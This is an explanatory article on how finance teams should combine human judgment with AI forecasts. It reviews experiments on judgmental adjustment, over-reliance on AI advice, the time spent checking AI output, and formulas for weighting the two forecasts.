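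Revilla and colleagues' explanation is that people see patterns that aren't there when a product has only a few weeks of erratic sales. With a longer history, they can recognise when something unusual happens and use what they know about it. The system can draw on data from the company's other products when a new one has little history.

These results are less solid than the pattern suggests. The experiment ran for 50 weeks, but the analysis used only the last one, in April 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting sales. New products made up 27% of the sample, so the group with people in all six steps probably contained only about 70 of them. The system's error 13 weeks ahead was also larger for established products than for new ones, which is odd if a long sales history makes forecasting easier. The experiment is good evidence that the right amount of human involvement varies, but weaker evidence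 for where people should step in.

The other experiment measured profit as well as accuracy. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports on a chain of spare-parts shops that uses an algorithm to decide how much stock to hold. Merchants, the staff who manage a range of products, could change the forecast that went into the algorithm for some products but not for others. Profit was 4.92% higher on average for the products whose forecasts they could change.

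The 20% of products with the highest gross margin accounted for 97% of that net gain, according to Kesavan and colleagues' appendix, which covers 17,476 products and 24 merchants. On some low-margin products, the merchants' changes reduced profit. Yet the merchants overrode the forecast for about 80% of established products, whether margins were high or low. They could have made the company more money by leaving many of the low-margin products alone. A finance team can likewise concentrate on the few budget lines that could change a decision, though nobody has tested this.

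The two experiments disagree about newer products. At the spare-parts chain, the merchants' involvement cut the mean squared error (which counts large misses heavily) by about 60% for products whose sales were still growing but made almost no difference for established ones. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at another large retailer, also reports that managers helped when past data was limited or uncertainty was high.

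Merchants may know more about a new product than forecasters do. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes merchants at a parts retailer negotiating with suppliers and looking for promising products. A merchant who chose a product has probably heard why customers might want it, while the forecasters in China had expertise in a whole category. The studies also define new products differently, and the spare-parts result for growing products is based on only 521 products. Neither experiment is enough to conclude that people should always, or never, adjust the forecast for a new product line.

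*Introducing Human Discretion* summarises research showing that managers' changes could make forecasts worse when the managers were responding to pressure from stakeholders or had the wrong incentives. This applies directly to budgets, where a divisional head who wants more money may have more information about the division than the model does and still give a worse estimate.

### When a change should help

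The clearest case for changing a forecast is an event that the model has no information about. If marketing has booked such an event, like a promotion for next month, the planner should probably raise the forecast. But someone first has to check that the baseline doesn't already allow for it, as with the promised order in the earlier revenue example.

When people have no new information, it is often best to leave the computer's forecast unchanged. Jeff Baker, a supply-chain consultant who teaches at MIT, gave an example in a debate hosted by the software company Lokad. At a meeting to review demand, the head of sales asked what new information anyone had about a forecast. Nobody had any, so they kept the algorithm's number.

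People find it hard to tell when a forecast needs adjusting because they can explain almost any movement in a graph. Fildes and Goodwin give the example of a forecaster who says that sales rose because customers were stocking up before a price increase, and that customers didn't do the same the year before because interest rates were high and they were uncertain. Each explanation sounds reasonable, but a person who can explain every rise and fall will find a reason to adjust even when the movement was random. The effort of adjusting can also make people feel that they have more control over the result than they do.

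Even real knowledge has to be good enough to outweigh the errors that come with it. Kesavan and colleagues set out the condition mathematically. Let ε be the model's error, meaning its forecast minus actual demand, and let η be the person's change. The variance of the error after the change is:

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

The middle term, var(η), is the extra variation that the person's changes introduce. The covariance is negative when the person tends to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. Leaving aside any steady bias, the changes therefore improve the forecast only if:

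cov(ε, η) < −½ var(η)

At the spare-parts chain, the merchants knew enough to more than make up for the noise their changes added to the forecast. The variance of the changes added about 2,361 to the error variance, but their covariance with the model's errors was about −2,065. Since the covariance counts twice, the error variance fell by nearly 1,770 overall.

The condition also explains how someone can change a forecast in the right direction and still make it worse. If a forecast is 10 units too high, lowering it by 20 makes it 10 units too low, and lowering it any further makes it less accurate than it was originally. The analyst who raised the $98 million baseline made this kind of mistake, because revenue beat the baseline by only a third of what she had added. A reviewer should therefore question the size of a change as well as the reason for it.

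### How people react to the "AI" label

People may treat an AI forecast differently from an equally accurate forecast made by an older model. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) describes two laboratory experiments and about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI system.

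McKinley and colleagues report that, in the laboratory, calling the system "AI" had no significant effect by itself. But when the system performed poorly, people made larger changes to forecasts labeled as AI than to those labeled as coming from a traditional model. Users at the retailer also reacted more strongly to poor performance from AI, and they changed AI forecasts more in general. In both settings, people adjusted forecasts less as a system improved.

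John Aloysius, one of the researchers, thinks people are more disappointed by AI's mistakes because they expect more from it. The laboratory results are better evidence for this than the retailer's, because at the retailer the system changed along with its name. Users there may have been reacting to other differences, such as how easy the forecasts were to understand.

A stronger reaction can be sensible if the system has a lasting bias, since users generally lowered forecasts that had been running too high and raised those that had been running too low. But if last month's miss was bad luck, a large correction adds noise to this month's forecast. Fildes and colleagues also identified the previous error as one of the unhelpful cues.

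This is likely to be a particular problem when a finance team has just adopted an AI tool, because the team has few past forecasts to judge it by. One bad quarter could lead people to override the tool heavily for the next three. Aloysius and his colleague Adriana Rossiter Hofer recommend training planners to step in when they know about a special event that the system doesn't account for, such as a supplier's strike, bad weather or a competitor's supply problems. The findings on adjustment are consistent with that advice, but these experiments didn't test whether such training works.

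### The argument over forecast value added

To decide who may change a forecast, companies need to know whose changes help. Critics doubt that companies can learn this from forecast value added. Doherty, whose critique appeared in the forecasting journal Foresight with several replies, argues that the measure can't separate insight from luck. Suppose a marketing manager raises the forecast because of a new slogan, and sales rise because a competitor has run out of stock. The manager gets credit for a more accurate forecast, even though the slogan didn't cause the rise in sales.

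His other main objection is that greater accuracy doesn't always make a company more money. Joannes Vermorel, Lokad's chief executive, made the same point in the debate with Baker. If a supplier has a minimum order, he said, a 90% accurate forecast and a 60% accurate one can lead to the same purchase. For a product that rarely sells, zero may be the most accurate forecast in most weeks, but a shop that acted on it would never stock the product.

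Doherty also warns that if managers judge departments by the measure, departments will start making changes just to look useful. He accepts the measure as a one-off check on overconfident planners. His arguments may still be right, but he is head of communication at Lokad, which sells software that automates these decisions and gains if customers stop relying on manual changes.

Baker is one of the measure's main defenders, although he had written in *Enhancements to the Forecast Value Added Framework* that it "has its weaknesses too" (Baker, 2023). He replies to critics that companies should use it to guide a small number of changes. He says they should look for valuable products with large errors, ask for substantial changes instead of minor ones, and have people state their assumptions so that others can check them later. His first rule is "Do no harm". He points to the food company Kraft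 Heinz, which tracks the share of its forecasts that people have largely left alone.

Baker cites a forecasting institute's survey of eight consumer-goods companies. For every $1 billion of revenue, cutting forecast error by 1% saved them $1.7 million in the costs of forecasting too high and about $1 million in the costs of forecasting too low. Even if those averages are right, they don't show that every improvement in accuracy raises profit. At the spare-parts chain, merchants' changes added more profit for products from large suppliers than for those from small ones, but there was no such difference in accuracy. A company should check both accuracy and profit when it can. For a budget, that may mean asking whether a more accurate forecast would have changed any spending decision.

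Vermorel would rather put people's knowledge into the model than let them change its output. If marketing plans to spend more on a product, the company can enter the planned spending as data and test on past campaigns whether it improves the forecast. The data is also still there when the model runs again, whereas a manual change may no longer make sense once the baseline forecast has changed. Baker agrees that companies should automate useful inputs over time, but he argues that some events have no precedent to learn from, so someone has to make a judgement.

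Doherty's point about luck is strongest for a single forecast. Over hundreds of reasonably independent forecasts, someone only guessing would be very unlikely to keep improving on the baseline. If someone did keep improving on it, the company might still not know why their changes worked, but it would have good reason to keep asking for them. Gilliland warns that small differences may be due to chance, and that a company should check for this before changing its process.

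A finance team usually has far fewer forecasts to judge by. If an analyst with no skill changes the revenue forecast every month, each change is as likely to help as to harm. She still has a 19% chance of improving at least eight of the year's twelve forecasts, and a 7% chance of improving at least nine. In a team of ten such analysts working independently, there is a 53% chance that at least one will improve nine or more, which a manager could easily mistake for skill.

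It is just as easy to mistake a skilled analyst for someone who is guessing. An analyst whose changes help 60% of the time in the long run would be valuable, but she has about a one-in-three chance of improving six or fewer of the twelve monthly forecasts in a year. With the usual 5% limit for false alarms, it would take around 150 forecasts, or more than twelve years, to have an 80% chance of telling her apart from a guesser. Even that might not be enough, because one misjudged contract can affect several months in a row, so the results aren't fully independent.

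Companies can learn whether a type of change improves forecasts sooner than they can learn whether a particular person's changes do. A team that forecasts 40 revenue and cost lines each month has 480 results after a year. Many of those lines will move together, so the results contain less information than 480 independent tests would. But they may be enough to show whether upward changes from the sales department usually help, or whether adjustments of less than 2% are worth the time they take.

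## Do people question the numbers an AI gives them?

People do question the numbers an AI gives them, but they often fail to question the wrong ones. In experiments, they tend to adjust their own estimates part of the way towards the AI's answer whether it is good or bad, so they accept some errors and reject some good advice. Checking can also take up much of the time that AI saves.

The evidence comes from experiments with executives, students and online participants, and from a survey by a software company. None of the researchers watched a finance team approve a real forecast. Most participants did an unfamiliar task once. An approver sees the same kinds of numbers every month and may learn which ones tend to be wrong.

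### The executive forecasting experiment

In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of Nvidia, the American AI chipmaker. Each looked at a chart of the recent price and privately wrote down a forecast for one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the stock in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to peers. Afterwards, everyone gave a revised forecast.

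In *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), executives who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by an average of $5.11, while those who talked to peers lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' revised forecasts proved less accurate than their first ones, while the discussion group's proved more accurate. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, which the researchers treated as a sign of overconfidence. That is a weak measure, since someone may have copied a figure from the screen.

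The experiment is better evidence of how the forecasts changed than of how accurate they were. Random assignment makes it likely that the $7.31 gap between the two groups' revisions came from whether they used ChatGPT or had a discussion. But which group was more accurate depended on what one stock did next. If both groups had started with an average forecast of $130, the ChatGPT users would have ended at about $135 and the discussion group at about $128. The discussion group's average would then have been closer if Nvidia finished below roughly $131.50, and the ChatGPT users' average would have been closer if it finished higher. A better month for Nvidia could therefore have reversed the result. Everyone who forecast in the same month also shared the same outcome, so the 300 participants provide far fewer than 300 independent tests of accuracy.

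The design also makes it hard to say what caused the gap. The executives who got ChatGPT did not talk to colleagues, and discussion may have kept the other group cautious. The study had no group that reconsidered alone, so the ChatGPT users might have raised their forecasts somewhat on a second look even without it. It also did not test using ChatGPT and then discussing its answer, the approach the researchers recommend to companies.

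Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest several reasons for the result, including ChatGPT's reliance on past trends, its confident and detailed answers, and executives' fear of looking naive in front of peers. The experiment didn't test any of them separately. The first fits Chen and colleagues' finding that language models extrapolate, and that they did so more strongly when trends in the data were less persistent. The version of ChatGPT in the experiment had no live market data. A current assistant that can search the news might give different advice, but executives might also trust it more.

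### Better than the person, or better than both

To measure over-reliance and under-reliance, researchers need to know how accurate the AI was by itself. Many studies omit this. They show that people with AI do better than people without it, but not whether the AI alone would have done better still.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments that measured how people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they mostly involved older AI, not chatbots. Two of the tasks, which the same researchers ran with equally accurate AI, show why the comparison matters.

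| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

AI made people more accurate in both tasks. But in the hotel task, accuracy would have been four percentage points higher if people had accepted every answer the AI gave. They must have overruled it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. In the bird task, they overruled it more often when it was wrong, and people using the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone.

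Vaccaro and colleagues averaged such results across different tasks using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, the usual spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54).

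In more than 95% of these cases, a person received the AI's output and then made the final decision, as an approver does. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust a machine's answer to it. If so, a finance director who has forecast a business for ten years may be more likely than a newly hired one to improve an AI's number. Their explanation is a hypothesis, though it fits the hotel and bird results.

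The overall pattern is the same with generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and had covered 420 papers by October 2026. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone, so the negative result is based on about 9% of the data. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, and the agents may have misread some of the others.

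Results varied so much between experiments that neither average can be used to predict the result in one company's budget process. Combinations of people and AI tended to do better when each handled different parts of the work, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments could explain this.

### When people accept too much or too little

Few people accept or reject AI advice outright. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), Choi, Kim and colleagues gave 400 South Korean employees a hypothetical pension balance to divide among 11 investment products, with a bonus that depended on performance. The employees, who all had workplace pensions of this kind, chose a portfolio and then saw one recommended by AI. The recommendation was randomly either a risky portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo or a cautious one from GPT-4o, and both models had worked from the same product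 information.

After seeing the recommendation, 81% of the employees changed their portfolios. Of those, 95% moved towards the advice, typically making about half of the suggested change. Overall, 37% of the difference between the risky and the cautious recommendations showed up in the final portfolios. A short written rationale had no detectable effect on how far people moved.

There is no single correct pension portfolio, so these employees weren't necessarily over-relying on AI. But they saw different advice by chance, and that advice changed how much risk they took without detectably improving their return for that risk. Something similar could happen in a company if two divisions used different chatbots to draft their budgets. The fieldwork took place in spring 2024, and people may have become more or less trusting of AI since.

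Moving halfway towards an AI's forecast is a poor rule when the forecasts vary in quality. Choi and colleagues cite research by Balakrishnan and others, published in 2026, in which people combined their own forecast with an algorithm's but barely changed the weight they gave the algorithm's forecast when it was more informative. Suppose revenue will be $100 million and a manager expects $110 million. If the AI forecasts $102 million and she moves halfway, she ends at $106 million, which is better than her own estimate but worse than the AI's, so she has relied on the AI too little. If the AI forecasts $130 million, moving halfway takes her to $120 million, so she has relied on it too much and would have done better to ignore it.

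Over-reliance can be much stronger when an AI gives a complete answer to a puzzle. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments, with 1,372 people, that used reasoning problems where the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong. Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set up to be right on some problems and confidently wrong on others. In the first experiment, participants were 25 percentage points more accurate than without AI when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Participants accepted its wrong answers 80% of the time, according to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*. Access to the chatbot also made them more confident, even though it was wrong about half the time.

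The gain was larger than the loss, so these participants probably scored slightly better on average than people without AI. A manager who looked only at average accuracy would miss the problem. Real tools aren't set up to mislead, but an approver can face much the same choice when a complete-looking forecast rests on a wrong assumption.

AI can also discourage people from admitting they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could decline to answer a question. Those with access to AI advice almost never did, although the advice was usually wrong. They answered more questions than participants without it, but got fewer right. The equivalent in a budget meeting would be approving a precise figure for a new product when nobody can estimate its sales yet.

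How many errors get caught also depends on who does the reviewing. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The task is similar to checking a spreadsheet against its source, although the reviewers were online workers without finance training. Their attitudes to AI, measured a week earlier, predicted their performance better than age or other demographic factors. Sceptics caught more errors than people who favoured automation, and were more accurate overall. Companies may therefore miss more mistakes if they give the reviewing to their keenest AI users.

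Scepticism does harm when the AI is right. People often stop using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it outperforms people overall, and demand planners made larger changes to forecasts labelled "AI" after poor performance. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) used bids to measure this reaction. In the
study, 577 people saw an AI tool fail on 10%, 30% or 50% of diagram-drawing tasks, then bid for a chance to use it and win 50 cents if it succeeded.

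The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. If the tool had kept succeeding at the rate people had just seen, the chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. Bids rose with the success rate people had seen, but too little, and those who had seen the best version undervalued it most. Some of the caution may have been sensible, because participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves and might have written them badly.

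### How much time checking takes

In a class at ESCP Business School in Berlin, students spent most of the time AI had saved them fixing its work. In *Human, AI, or both?*, Khajehpour and Pina (2026) had 11 groups of master's students prepare slides comparing the economies of two countries, using 25 years of official data where available. Each group first made the slides by hand, then used ChatGPT's Deep Research feature to make another set. Some members then corrected ChatGPT's version while others evaluated it.

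Ten groups recorded times for both methods. Working by hand took an average of 214 person-minutes, and producing the AI version took 126. Fixing the AI version took another 73, so corrections used up about five-sixths of the 87 minutes saved. Six groups were faster with AI and four were slower. The small overall saving depends on one group that spent 480 minutes working by hand. Without that group, using AI took about 10% longer. The figures exclude the time the other students spent evaluating the AI's slides.

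The corrections didn't reliably improve the slides. The average grade was 81 out of 100 for slides made by hand, 85 for the AI's and 84 for the corrected version. Corrections raised the grade in three groups, lowered it in five and left it unchanged in three. The two worst AI versions, which had each scored 50, rose to 70 and 90, but three that had scored 100 fell to 80 or 90. With so few groups, some of this may be chance or uneven grading, but students seem to have relied too little on good AI drafts. One group had plotted exchange rates incorrectly by hand and then marked the AI's correct version as wrong because it didn't match.

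Finance teams also report spending a lot of time checking AI outputs. Datarails, which sells financial planning software, puts the average at 26% of working time, or more than ten hours of a 40-hour week, in *Finance Teams Now Spend a Quarter of Their Week Fact-Checking AI* (2026). Bacudo's *CFOs spend 26% of time checking AI outputs, survey finds* (2026) reports that the figure comes from a survey of 270 CFOs and finance leaders at American companies with more than 1,000 employees. Of these, 96% said checking took at least 10% of their time, and 8% said it took more than half.

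These are leaders' estimates, not time records, and Datarails benefits if companies conclude that general-purpose chatbots need too much checking. The survey gives no figure for the time that AI saved, so it can't show whether the teams saved time overall. Other responses suggest why they check. Of the respondents, 56% said that colleagues had received materially different answers from a language model when using the same prompt and data, and 65% said their most common frustration was a confident answer based on the wrong data. Only 5% would trust AI to produce a report for the board without human review.

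### Why reviewers miss errors

The best-tested reason people don't question AI figures is the effort of correcting them. Beck and colleagues randomly assigned some reviewers to supply the correct figure whenever they marked an AI figure as wrong. Those reviewers engaged less and accepted more wrong figures. Finance teams may create the same incentive without noticing, since an analyst who rejects a drafted budget line usually has to rebuild it, while accepting it takes one click.

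Paying people for accuracy may not be enough to make them question an AI's answers. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect in Beck and colleagues' experiment, although in the experiments on saying "I don't know", it led people to follow AI advice less and get more answers right. According to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), participants in Shaw and Nave's third experiment were far more likely to override wrong AI answers when they received both payment and immediate feedback on each answer, but wrong AI answers still lowered their accuracy.

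Feedback may matter more than explanations. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 gave participants the right answers as they went along. When people got explanations from the AI but no feedback, the two together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When people got both explanations and feedback, the two together tended to do better (g = 0.3), but that estimate is uncertain and no study had randomly varied the feedback. A finance team making a quarterly forecast learns the right answer only months later, when many other things have changed.

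Researchers often blame fluent, detailed answers for people's failure to question an AI's numbers, but the evidence is mixed. Parra-Moyano and colleagues say that ChatGPT's detail impressed many executives, but they didn't compare detailed answers with plain ones. Choi and colleagues made that comparison and found that adding a rationale had no detectable effect. However, their rationale was only a short paragraph, and neither recommendation contained a planted error. Researchers could settle the question by giving reviewers the same wrong forecast with and without a polished commentary and comparing how many catch the error.

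Shaw and Nave tested time pressure more directly. In their experiment with 485 people, described in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, half had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Correct AI answers made up for some of the accuracy lost to the time limit, but wrong ones lowered accuracy with or without the limit. Beck and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people stuck more closely to an AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide. We can reasonably expect the same in the last days before a budget deadline, though nobody has measured it there.

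Rare errors are harder to study, and their effect on finance reviewers is still conjecture. If 2% of an AI's budget lines are wrong, a reviewer who carefully checks 40 lines a month will find no errors in about 45% of months. She may reasonably start to check less carefully, and then miss an error in a later month. The bidding experiment gives this idea some indirect support, since people who saw fewer errors were willing to pay more to use the tool. But it measured willingness to use AI, not the ability to spot its mistakes.

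The idea that analysts lose skill when they rely on AI is also conjecture in finance. Shaw and Nave point to research on endoscopy, in which doctors who had regularly used AI became worse at diagnosis without it. Wharton Executive Education warns that other professionals could lose their judgement in the same way, but it gives no measurements. An analyst who no longer builds forecasts might stop noticing when a growth rate looks wrong. A company could test for this by having its analysts prepare a few forecasts each year without AI and comparing the accuracy of those forecasts over time.

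## How can an AI forecast be used as one input rather than the answer?

The simplest way is for someone to write down an estimate before seeing the AI's forecast, then combine the two numbers with a formula chosen in advance. In the few direct comparisons, this was more accurate than letting one forecaster see the other's answer and decide how much to adjust their own. But it helps only if the person's errors differ from the AI's, and a fixed formula can give too little weight to important knowledge, such as news of a cancelled contract.

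Most of the evidence comes from laboratory tasks, such as predicting test scores or product sales, and from questions about world events. Participants in these tasks often had no information beyond the model's inputs, whereas a finance team often has some. This difference matters most when a company decides whether to limit people's changes to the forecast.

### Estimating before looking

People who see a model's estimate before making their own tend to stay close to it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to estimate how high-school students had ranked on a maths test. Those who saw a statistical model's estimates beforehand gave answers that differed from the model's by 8 percentile points on average, compared with 19 for those who never saw them.

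Staying close to the model's estimates made these participants more accurate, because the model was better at the task than they were. So an estimate people make before seeing the AI's isn't necessarily more accurate, but it records their independent judgment, which a team can combine with the AI's number or check against the result.

Writing down an estimate doesn't stop people from abandoning it. The executives who forecast Nvidia's share price all recorded a number first, and those who then consulted ChatGPT still changed theirs to a worse one. A team therefore also needs a rule for what to do with its own estimate and the AI's.

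Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a rule for yes-or-no decisions in which a person and an AI decide separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. Across 10 data sets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake reviews, the rule was always more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall.

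The gain came from cases in which the AI was right and the first person was wrong. People who received correct advice that contradicted their own answer adopted it only 34% of the time, but an independent second person sided with the AI 71% of the time. The rule did worse when the AI was wrong, because the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who had already reached a different answer themselves. The rule did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. With a less reliable AI, such as an agent building a complicated financial model, the rule could do harm.

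Berger and colleagues simulated this procedure by pairing answers that people had given on their own, so the second person never knew that a colleague and the AI had disagreed. The procedure also takes more work, since it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

For a forecast, a team would have to decide what counts as agreement, because two revenue estimates will almost never match exactly. It might accept the average when the numbers are within 3% of each other and otherwise ask a second analyst for an estimate, though nobody has tried this with budgets. In the earlier example, the analyst's $108 million and the model's $98 million are too far apart, so the team would have asked a second analyst.

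### Combining the two numbers

The simplest way to combine an AI forecast with a manager's is to average the two. *Judgmental selection of forecasting models*, by Petropoulos, Kourentzes and colleagues (2018), traces the idea to a 1990 study by Blattberg and Hoch, who called an equal split "a nonoptimal but pragmatic solution". In the five companies Blattberg and Hoch studied, managers' forecasts explained about 25% of the variation that the statistical models had missed, according to Feddersen (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*.

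Averaging two forecasts can also be more accurate than letting one forecaster revise after seeing the other's. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), GPT-4 and Claude 2 became 17% to 28% more accurate after seeing the median human forecast, but a simple average of the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still.

If a team knows how large each forecaster's errors usually are, it can calculate a better weight. Suppose neither forecast is biased, the AI's errors have a standard deviation of a, the person's have a standard deviation of h, and the correlation between them is ρ. If the AI's forecast gets weight w and the person's gets 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is:

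w²a² + (1 − w)²h² + 2w(1 − w)ρah

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight that makes this variance smallest:

w = (h² − ρah) / (a² + h² − 2ρah)

Say the AI's errors have a standard deviation of $6 million and the person's $8 million. The table shows the results for different correlations.

| Correlation between errors | Best weight on AI | Combined error, best weight | Combined error, equal split |
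|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | $4.8 million | $5.0 million |
| 0.25 | 0.68 | $5.3 million | $5.6 million |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | $5.8 million | $6.1 million |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | $6.0 million | $6.6 million |

When the AI's and the person's errors are independent, the person's forecast should get more than a third of the weight even though it is less accurate, and the combination is more accurate than either forecast alone. When the correlation between their errors reaches 0.75, the person's weight falls to zero. An analyst who has seen the AI's forecast and moved most of the way towards it may therefore add nothing to it.

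An equal split loses little accuracy when the errors are independent, but once their correlation passes about 0.46, it is less accurate than the AI alone. A team with only a dozen past forecasts can't estimate the correlation well, so an equal split is a reasonable start if the two forecasters seem about equally good and use different information. The formula also applies only if neither forecast is biased. If a sales director's forecasts are usually $10 million too high, an equal split passes on $5 million of that, so the team should correct for the bias first.

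Giving the AI's and the person's forecasts equal weight can also reduce accuracy when one forecaster is much better than the other. Even if their errors are independent, the average is less accurate than the AI alone once the person's errors are more than about 1.7 times as large as the AI's. Skill can differ widely. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), language models and people ranked 30 live crowdfunding projects by how much money they would raise. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual results, while the correlations for three business-school-trained experts ranged from 0.04 to 0.45. With only 30 projects, though, even the gap between the model and the best expert could be due to chance.

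### When a whole team consults one AI

Averaging several people's forecasts cancels out their errors only to the extent that those errors differ. Suppose nine analysts consult the same AI, which gives all their forecasts a shared error with a standard deviation of $4 million. Each analyst also has an individual error of $6 million. The error of their average is:

√(4² + 6²/9) = √20 ≈ $4.5 million

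The average of nine fully independent forecasts with the same total variance would have a typical error of √(52/9), or about $2.4 million. Adding more analysts who use the same AI cannot bring the error below $4 million. The analysts' close agreement may also reassure an approver who doesn't know that they all started from the same number.

The problem can arise even if everyone uses the AI sensibly, according to *Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD. If the AI again has an error of $6 million, and nine people have independent errors of $8 million each, each person is right to give the AI a weight of 0.64. But the AI then has the same weight in the group's average, which has an error of $4.0 million. The average of the nine people's first estimates has an error of only $2.7 million. The best combination gives the AI a weight of about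 0.16 and has an error of $2.4 million.

INSEAD's remedy uses the forecasts people made before and after seeing the AI's. It moves the average of the later forecasts towards or away from the average of the earlier ones, depending on whether the AI had too much or too little influence. In three laboratory experiments, the result was at least as accurate as the AI alone, the group without AI and the group with it, and often more accurate. A company can use this method only if it has kept the first estimates. Colleagues in a real finance team read the same reports, so their first estimates will be less independent than in the example, and the gain will probably be smaller.

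*Neutral Pivoting* (2024) addresses the information that colleagues have in common even without AI. Each person gives a forecast and guesses the average of everyone else's. Shared information affects both numbers, but private knowledge mainly affects a person's own forecast. The gap between the two numbers therefore suggests whether private knowledge is raising or lowering the forecast. The method needs no record of past accuracy, so it would suit a team forecasting a new product.

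Forecasters may be more likely to make the same errors when they see each other's numbers than when they use the same method. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) analysed the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament. Pairs of teammates, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams. Forecasters who had received the same training shared no more errors than those with different training. Teams may not have been formed at random, so their members may have been alike in other ways.

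A second company's AI may not provide a very independent forecast. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions about world events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. This figure probably overstates how alike the models are, because two forecasters who both answer 50% will have the same error whatever happens.

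*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that mixing newer models was worthwhile. With a budget of five forecasts per question, the best choice was to divide them among four models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. A second forecast from the same model added much less, so a team that wants a second AI opinion is better off using a different model. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, also notes that a weaker forecaster with unrelated errors can add more than a stronger but redundant one.

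It is still uncertain how much real groups' forecasts suffer when members share an AI. In *AI-augmented predictions*, language-model assistants made individual forecasters more accurate, and the data did not consistently show that less varied forecasts made the group less accurate. Spiro likewise did not detect that language models influenced the crowd at Metaculus, a forecasting website, though the test was too small to rule out a modest effect. Metaculus also attracts experienced forecasters, who may be less likely than a busy finance team to copy an AI's answer.

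### Using what only the person knows

Combining an AI forecast with an analyst's own at a fixed weight gives her guesses as much influence as her real information. Suppose an AI forecasts $10 million for each of two customers. The analyst has no special information about the first and guesses $12 million. She knows that the second has cancelled half its orders, so she forecasts $5 million. Averaging her forecasts with the AI's gives $11 million and $7.5 million. She would do better to keep the AI's forecast for the first customer and use her own for the second.

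People often make this mistake even when they don't use a formula. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants combining a forecast with their own gave an average weight of 0.65 to a company's AI, and 0.55 each to a personal AI and a human expert. Such averages can look sensible even when people make poor decisions about individual forecasts.

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, the research by Balakrishnan and others mentioned earlier, describes an experiment in which participants predicted demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm. They sometimes had information that the algorithm lacked. Giving the algorithm the same weight whether or not they had this information raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. Showing them which information the algorithm used cut the error by 25%. In another experiment, steering participants towards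 changing the forecast only because of their private information cut the error by 34%.

A company can ask its analysts for an adjustment to the AI forecast instead of a complete forecast. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking people how much the algorithm should change its forecast to account for information it doesn't use. In the example, the analyst would answer zero for the first customer and minus $5 million for the second. In the paper's mathematical models, this produces more accurate predictions than asking for a complete forecast, because people's judgements contain random error and leaving the rest of the forecast to the algorithm keeps some of that error out.

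As with the promised order in the earlier example, the analyst has to know what the AI has already accounted for, or she may count the cancelled orders twice. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model what happens when people ignore this overlap in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. An AI's value to a person is the improvement they could achieve by using it perfectly, and double counting reduces that value.

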